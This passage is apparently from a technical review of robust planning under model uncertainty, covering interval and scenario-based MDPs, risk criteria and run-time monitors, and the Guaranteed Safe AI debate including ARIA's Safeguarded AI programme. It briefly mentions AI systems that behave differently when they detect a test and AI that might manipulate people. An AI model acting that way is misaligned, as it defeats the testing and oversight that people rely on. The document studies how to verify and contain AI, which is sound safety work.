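In a second experiment, the learner updated its model as it went and used the optimistic policy to collect more data. Planning with the whole polytope needed up to ten times fewer trajectories than planning with pooled counts to reach the same guarantees. However, guaranteeing the stated confidence would require confidence sequences instead of the paper's fixed-sample intervals.

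The region can also be empty. If the counts at B had given 0.40–0.50, no pair of loss rates would fit, because A and C allow an average of at most 0.35. Using separate intervals would hide this conflict. If the formulas are correct, the probability of an empty region is at most the permitted error, so an empty region is evidence that the formulas are wrong.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend falling back on the original intervals when the region is empty. But if the formulas are right, an empty region means that at least one interval doesn't contain the true value. If the formulas are wrong, pooling may have combined counts from transitions with different probabilities. A safer fallback would be to compute new intervals from each transition's own counts, with the error probability divided among all the transitions.

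### Sampling the unknowns

Some unknowns vary from one mission to the next. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that has to carry a load through a valley where the wind changes from day to day. The worst-case probability of success over all weather may be close to zero because of one rare storm, even if the drone could fly safely on most days.

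Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, revise this work and ask on what share of days the drone can meet its requirement. They treat the parameters as random and use the scenario approach, which replaces an unknown distribution with samples from it:

1. Draw $N$ independent sets of parameter values, for instance from weather records.
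2. Solve the ordinary MDP for each draw.
3. Take the worst of the $N$ results as the threshold.

With confidence $1-\alpha$, a new draw then meets the threshold with probability at least

$$\eta = \alpha^{1/N}.$$

To see why, suppose the threshold covers less than a share $\eta$ of all possible draws. All $N$ draws must have landed within that share, which happens with probability at most $\eta^N$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the formula. At 90% confidence, ten draws guarantee coverage of only 79%, while 100 draws guarantee 97.7%. Guaranteeing 99% coverage at 99.9% confidence takes 688 draws, and raising the confidence to 99.9999% only doubles that number.

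Each draw fixes all the parameters for the whole model, which preserves the dependence between transitions. The argument uses only one number per draw, the solution of its MDP, so the required number of draws doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, though the time to solve each MDP does.

If the requirement sets the threshold in advance, some draws may violate it. With $k$ violations, Badings and colleagues find the guaranteed share $\eta$ by solving

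$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} (1-\eta)^i\, \eta^{N-i} = \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

This is a Clopper–Pearson bound with the permitted error divided by $N$, as with the noise samples in the drone abstraction. The division is unnecessary here because, with a fixed threshold, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. With two violations in ten draws and 90% confidence, the published formula gives a lower bound of 39% on the probability that a new draw causes no violation, while the plain Clopper–Pearson bound gives 55%. With 20 violations in 100 draws, the figures are 65% and 74%.

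The drone model has 900 parameters and about 10,000 states. The requirement is that some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9. If all wind directions are equally likely, 5,000 draws, which took 9.5 minutes, give 99.99% confidence that such a policy exists on at least 90.6% of days. When the wind favours one direction, the figure drops to about 77%. The paper's text mentions 1,000 draws, but the width of the bounds fits the 5,000 in its table. The 2019 version used 1,000 draws for a model with 2,500 parameters and 266,880 states, but its percentages aren't reliable because its formulas contained an error that the later paper corrects.

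Tests on standard benchmarks used 1,000 to 25,000 draws and models with up to 8.4 million states. With 25,000 draws, the share of parameter values that meet the requirement was typically known to within about three percentage points. In Badings and colleagues' table for one benchmark, raising the confidence from 90% to 99.99% lowers the bound by only 0.0037. They also report that lowering a bound for that benchmark by 0.0003 raised its confidence from 97.5% to 99.99%, but this comparison mixes an average over ten runs with a separate calculation.

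The method assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution as future conditions. Weather records from consecutive days are not independent, so 1,000 days of data may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. The method also doesn't apply directly to an unknown that never varies, such as the loss rate of one particular radio, because there is no distribution to draw from.

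### One policy for conditions nobody has seen

Under the guarantee above, a suitable policy exists for each new draw, but the drone has to measure the day's conditions and compute that policy before it takes off. Rickard and colleagues tested what happens without knowing the conditions by computing a policy for one draw and using it on another. With 200 draws, the formula limits the risk of missing the threshold to 5.6%, but in the drone model the reused policies missed it 75% to 80% of the time.

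They therefore look for a single policy that works for all the sampled conditions. Their method starts from random actions and repeatedly finds the sample on which the current policy does worst. It then shifts the action probabilities in the direction that helps most on that sample, taking smaller and smaller steps. For comparison, they build an interval MDP in which each interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of a transition probability among the samples. The interval MDP ignores the dependence between transitions, so its wind can push the drone left into one obstacle and right into another on the same flight.

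| Drone model, 200 draws | New policy for each draw | Single policy | Interval MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even wind: success probability | 0.301 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
| Even wind: time | 978 s | 85,719 s | 238 s |
| Wind mostly one way: success probability | 0.564 | 0.444 | 0.050 |
| Wind mostly one way: time | 811 s | 92,440 s | 196 s |

Keeping the dependence triples the computed success probability with even wind and raises it almost ninefold in the other case. It also lengthens the calculation from four minutes to about a day. On three smaller benchmarks, the intervals gave the same or nearly the same result as the single policy, so how much rectangularity worsens the result depends heavily on the model.

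These success probabilities come with a bound on the risk that a new draw gives a lower value, rather than a worst-case guarantee. The bound depends on how many samples would each change the solution if removed. For the single policy with even wind, the bound is 24.5%, and about 8% of new draws fell below 0.195. For the interval MDP, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative, although only 1.5% of new draws fell below its threshold.

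The theorem behind the 24.5% figure holds only if the policy is optimal for the samples, and Rickard and colleagues have only experimental evidence that their search converges to such a policy. Testing the finished policy on fresh samples gives a bound that holds however the planner found the policy. If the policy's performance fell below 0.195 on 15 of 200 fresh samples, a Clopper–Pearson bound would limit the risk to about 18% at the same confidence level.

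### A few shared factors

Another approach restricts the form of the dependence so that planning stays easy. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, build all the transition distributions from a small number $r$ of shared factors:

$$P(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s').$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, known only to lie in a set $\mathcal{W}_i$. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, nonnegative and sum to 1. In a medical model, for example, one factor could describe the next health state of patients who respond to treatment, and another could describe it for patients who don't. The weights would be the known probabilities of responding and not responding, given the treatment and current state.

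Nature chooses each factor once for the whole model, so the sets at different states depend on each other. But all the states agree on the worst choice. The worst $w_i$ is the one with the lowest expected next value, and neither the current state nor the action affects that comparison. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \nu \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a) \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}_i} \sum_{s'} w(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

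With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 5 factors, each pass solves 5 inner problems instead of 10,000. The policy still needs only one fixed action per state.

This agreement also means that the dependence has no effect on the guarantee. If nature could choose the factors again for every state and action, it would make the same choices, and the equation wouldn't change. The benefit over separate sets for every state and action is faster computation and only five distributions to estimate from the pooled data. The argument also fails if the reward depends on the next state, because the worst factor can then differ between states. The 2024 result by Grand-Clément and others does not rule out this kind of restriction on the rewards.

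The slippery floor doesn't fit this form. A slip leads to a different next cell from each starting point, so the shared unknown is in the weights, which the method assumes are known. If the robot can tell a wet floor from a dry one, the operator can instead add the floor's condition to the state. Suppose the slip probability is 0.35 to 0.40 on a wet floor and 0.10 to 0.15 on a dry one, and the floor doesn't change during the trip. The chance of reaching the loading bay is then 0.21 to 0.26 when wet and 0.085 to 0.135 when dry, and an ordinary interval MDP is enough to compute both. If the robot can't observe the floor's condition, the model becomes a POMDP.

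## What the worst-case bound means and what it leaves out

A robust planner counts a barely credible model as much as a likely one, so it may give up a good result under nearly every plausible model to avoid a bad result under one that is almost certainly false. This is the strongest objection to worst-case planning. More data don't fully answer it, because they shrink the set of models but the planner still treats those at the edge like those in the middle.

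### Four criteria and four routes

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new building where the floor is either normal or slippery. The operator can't tell which, but nine in ten similar buildings have a normal floor. Four routes lead to the goal, with these chances of success:

| Route | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Average | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.932 | 0.740 |
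| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | **0.944** | 0.880 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.923 | **0.895** |
| D | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

A worst-case planner looks only at the lower of the two chances and takes route D. The alternatives all use the 90% and 10%:

- The Bayesian average weights each model by its probability, which favours route B.
- A percentile criterion picks the route with the highest result that it reaches with at least a chosen probability, say 80%. The normal floor alone accounts for 90%, so the slippery column drops out and route A wins.
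- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst share of cases, here 20%. Half of that share is the slippery floor and half is the normal one, which favours route C.

With two models, each criterion amounts to a weight on the slippery floor. The weight is 0% for the percentile, 10% for the average, 50% for CVaR and 100% for the worst case. If only one building in 10,000 had a slippery floor, planners using the first three criteria would all choose route A. The worst-case planner would still choose D, and its success rate in the other 9,999 buildings would be ten percentage points lower than with A. The percentile planner has the opposite fault, because it would choose A even if the robot never got across a slippery floor.

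If an uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 80%, a policy has at least an 80% chance of matching or beating its worst result over the set. Robust planning over the set therefore gives a lower bound for the percentile criterion, which is the result the policy reaches with probability 80%.

### Why most criteria don't fit a backward recursion

Robust value iteration works backwards and stores one number per state. Benyamine and colleagues ask which other criteria allow the same method. They treat the minimum, the average, percentiles and CVaR as risk measures applied to a policy's expected return under the unknown model.

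One of their examples, retold here with a machine, shows how the average fails. The machine earns 1 in every period that it begins in working order, and each later period counts half as much as the one before. It survives each period with the same unknown probability $X$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1-X/2}\right] = 2\ln 2 \approx 1.386.$$

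A backward recursion that uses the average survival probability of ½ at every step solves $v = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\, v$, which gives 1.333. Using the average this way makes the chance of surviving two periods ¼, but the correct chance is the average of $X^2$, which is ⅓. Surviving the first period is evidence that $X$ is high, and a recursion that stores one number per state cannot account for that evidence. The worst case avoids this problem because it is $X = 0$ in every period, whatever happened before, so the recursion and the correct calculation both give 1.

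The value of 1.333 would be right if chance drew a new $X$ in every period. Benyamine and colleagues prove that this distinction holds in general for risk measures that depend only on how probable each return is and never fall when the returns rise. If the model is drawn once and stays fixed, only the minimum and the maximum satisfy the recursion in every MDP of a broad class. If chance draws a new model at each step, the average does too, but percentiles and CVaR still do not.

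The proof starts from a small MDP with two possible next states. A recursion adds up their contributions, so the score for the sum of two independent uncertain returns must equal the sum of their scores. CVaR, the average over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes, does not satisfy this rule. Suppose two independent returns are each 0 with probability 10% and otherwise 1. The average of the worst 10% of outcomes is 0 for each return but 0.9 for their sum, because both returns are 0 only 1% of the time.

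By a known theorem, any measure that obeys the rule is a mixture of entropic risk measures, a family that runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum. The further condition that doubling every return must double the score leaves only the minimum, the average, the maximum, and mixtures of these three. A last condition, on products of independent returns, excludes the mixtures.

The other criteria can still be used. With a short list of candidate models, the operator can add the identity of the true model to the state as a hidden variable. Optimising the average then becomes a POMDP, in which the robot's belief retains the evidence that the recursion discards, but POMDPs are hard to solve. Percentile optimisation is NP-hard whether or not the model stays fixed, and Benyamine and colleagues describe the complexity of optimising CVaR as unknown.

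Another solution is to apply CVaR afresh at every step, which makes the recursion valid by construction. For the two returns above, this nested version gives 0 instead of 0.9. That value no longer describes the worst 10% of outcomes, so it is harder to explain to whoever has to approve the plan.

### What the worst case offers in return

The worst-case bound needs no prior. The 10% chance of a slippery floor came from records of other buildings, and without such records someone would have to guess it. Route A has the best average if that chance is below 6.25%, B up to 33%, C up to 71%, and D above that. An operator who guessed 5% instead of 10% would therefore choose route A, which fails half the time on a slippery floor. Route D's guarantee of 0.88 holds on either floor, so it doesn't depend on the estimate.

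Other people can also check the bound. In a discounted problem, a reviewer who distrusts the planner can take the policy and its claimed values and apply one pass of the robust update for that policy. If no value falls, they are all valid lower bounds for the given sets. Running the robot can also test the bound. If the success rate on route D were at least 0.88, the chance of completing 75 or fewer of 100 trips would be less than one in 3,000, so such a result would be strong evidence against the bound. The 0.944 for route B is an average over many buildings, so trips in a single building could not refute it, no matter how many there were.

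Choosing a route by its worst case makes sense when one failure is unacceptable or nobody has a credible prior. For thousands of cheap deliveries in buildings like those on record, it is a poor criterion because it ignores the information in the records. An operator can also combine the worst case with the average. If the operator needs only a guarantee of at least 0.80, route B is the best choice because it has the highest average among the routes that meet that guarantee.

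### Errors that lie outside every set

Whatever the criterion, the planner chooses only among the models specified in advance. The proof that the bound applies to the real robot assumes that the true model is one of them, and this assumption can be false in several ways.

The state may omit a relevant variable, such as battery level. Suppose the long route's crash probability is 1% with a full battery and 21% with a low one, and a fifth of the logged trips began with a low battery. The 2,000 trips would still contain about 100 crashes, and the Hoeffding interval would again be 0.012 to 0.088. On a day when every trip starts with a low battery, the crash probability is 21%, more than twice the highest value in that interval. Letting nature choose again at every visit doesn't help, because each choice must still lie within the interval.

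In operation, this error appears as clustered failures. The overall frequency looks right, but crashes tend to follow other crashes or happen mostly in the evening. The operator can check for this by splitting the counts by anything in the logs that the state leaves out, such as battery charge, time of day or the previous outcome. The 400 low-battery trips would contain about 84 crashes and the other 1,600 about 16, an obvious difference. A cause that no sensor records is much harder to find.

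Conditions may also change after the data were collected. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on AI safety, give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. Test results from before then may no longer apply. (Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a million miles without an intervention suggest a failure rate below one per million miles. That is optimistic even if nothing changes, since a car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of a clean million. The 95% bound is about three failures per million miles.)

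A running score can detect such a change. The operator starts it at 1 and multiplies it by 0.15/0.088 after each crash on the long route and by 0.85/0.912 after each trip without one. As long as the crash probability stays at or below 0.088, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. If the probability has risen to 15%, the score takes about 230 trips to reach 100, and the robot crashes about 34 times in those trips. Trips without a crash push the score towards zero, so the operator has to restart it regularly, and each restart adds to the chance of a false alarm. Monitoring something more frequent than crashes, such as wheel slip, gives an earlier warning, provided the operator knows how slip relates to crashes.

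An outcome, such as theft, may be missing from the list. The omission shows up when a trip fits no listed outcome or when sensors give readings that no listed state would produce, unless the software forces every trip into the nearest category. It helps to add "anything else" as an outcome and count it as failure. If none of the 2,000 trips ended that way, its probability is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, so including it weakens the guarantee very little. This bound covers unlisted events only at the rate they occurred while the data were collected. It does not cover a new kind of event or measure how much worse than a crash such an event might be.

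Finally, the requirement may be wrong. A robot can meet a requirement to reach its goal in 95% of trips and still block a fire door on each of those trips. The statistical monitors detect no problem, because the model's predictions are correct. The error shows up in complaints, near misses and accidents during runs that met the requirement, so people have to review successful runs as well as failures. Software that writes the requirements can add more errors. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, translations from ordinary language into formal logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

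### Acting on the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, describes a common engineering design with two controllers. An advanced controller runs the system until observations stop matching the model, and then a simpler backup takes over. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the system stays where the backup could still rescue it, so the advanced controller doesn't have to be safe over a whole mission.

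A convex MDP can supply this check. First compute the backup's guaranteed chance of reaching safety from each state, $W(s)$. Then allow the advanced controller to take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{F}_s^a} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, W(s') \ge 0.99.$$

Suppose an action leads either to a state where the backup succeeds with probability 0.999 or to one where it succeeds with probability 0.90. If the chance of reaching the second state is at most 5%, the worst-case probability of success is 0.994 and the action is allowed. If that chance could be as high as 12%, the worst case falls to 0.987 and the backup takes over. The permitted risks still add up over a long run, as they did for the shield that tracks a set of beliefs.

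The backup's guarantee also depends on a model. If the floor is more slippery than any model in the sets allows, $W$ is also wrong. The best backup is therefore one that relies on very few assumptions, such as stopping, which works for a delivery robot in a corridor but not for an aircraft.

A safety proof covers what happens if the model is right, and run-time monitoring tests whether it is. A reader commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooks this condition, praising monitoring but calling it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound that accounts for model error. If a policy is proven safe for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 95% over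 50 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The logs don't supply $\epsilon$, because it covers the events the model got wrong.

For agents built on language models, run-time monitoring is the most mature form of verification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and finds no other approach with demonstrated use in production. Monitoring's guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. The survey cites an experiment on τ-Bench, a test of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Scarbro and Mangal's shield caused a similar problem when it left their robots stuck.

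### Guaranteed safe AI

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification as one type of evidence, alongside others such as expert judgement. The quality of a verification result as evidence depends on the soundness of the proof and on how well the verified model matches the system as built.

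Dalrymple and colleagues want formal evidence at the centre of the argument for powerful AI systems. They argue that testing can find failures but can't rule them out, especially if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
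- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

The world model has to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. A convex MDP is a small example of a model that combines the two. Seshia, who helped name convex MDPs, is also a co-author of this proposal, which mentions PCTL as one possible specification language.

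Knightian uncertainty matters most for modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead assigning each person a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. Nature again chooses from a set, but on a much larger scale, and if the set includes everything a person might do, it may be impossible to guarantee anything.

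### Can anyone build the models?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its onboard software, but only against programming errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so eliminating every bug would still leave about 80% of it.

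The threats that worry AI researchers are harder to model than a landing. Dickson writes that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, the state of the art was simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't even clear whose minds the model should include. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress. He favours verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

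Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. It can give a range for a quantity, as long as the true value lies within it, which is the principle behind uncertainty sets. For the virus, one could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. That would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating the human body. The reply works for cell entry by viral proteins. But Dickson also mentions a harmful sequence that someone inserts into human DNA with gene-editing tools. A test for cell entry doesn't cover that, so it is another outcome the model doesn't list.

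Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them. This is true and helps auditors, but writing down a false assumption doesn't make it less dangerous. They further argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would prove that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because such a system could observe and correct its mistakes as it went and would need only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound everything that might go wrong, using a model that people can read.

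Ammann considers the approach best suited to domains that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet the approach is supposed to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology for this purpose. Restricting the system's output, for instance to a provably unique answer, avoids the question for some tasks but not for general-purpose assistants, where the critics have the better case.

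For narrower systems, experience with convex MDPs suggests that the answer varies and that one kind of failure is easy to see. If the sets are sound but too wide, the guarantee drops to zero, as it did for the simulated car on a coarse grid until the researchers refined the calculation. Sets that are too narrow are harder to detect, because they produce a high guarantee with no warning that it may be wrong.

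### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as energy networks, under mathematical safety guarantees. A verified "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before they took effect.

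The programme has since changed direction twice. First, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped the selection of a team that would have received £18 million for machine-learning research. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky dual-use AI might not become openly available. Existing application projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could run to their scheduled end.

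Ammann took over as director and writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The money for machine learning now goes to open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs for people to audit. The thesis still calls for a framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The active theory projects on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include work on verifying stochastic models and on certificates for temporal logic, while several others have closed.

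ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes the current call, which is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Proposals for this round are due by 31 October 2026. This is a sensible use of formal methods, and Hatfield-Dodds would probably agree, but it tests the part of the programme that critics dispute least. Many proofs about software need no transition probabilities. Later projects will have to test whether anyone can build sound and useful models of physical systems with people in them. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann lists as an open question whether there will be another call for applications that year.
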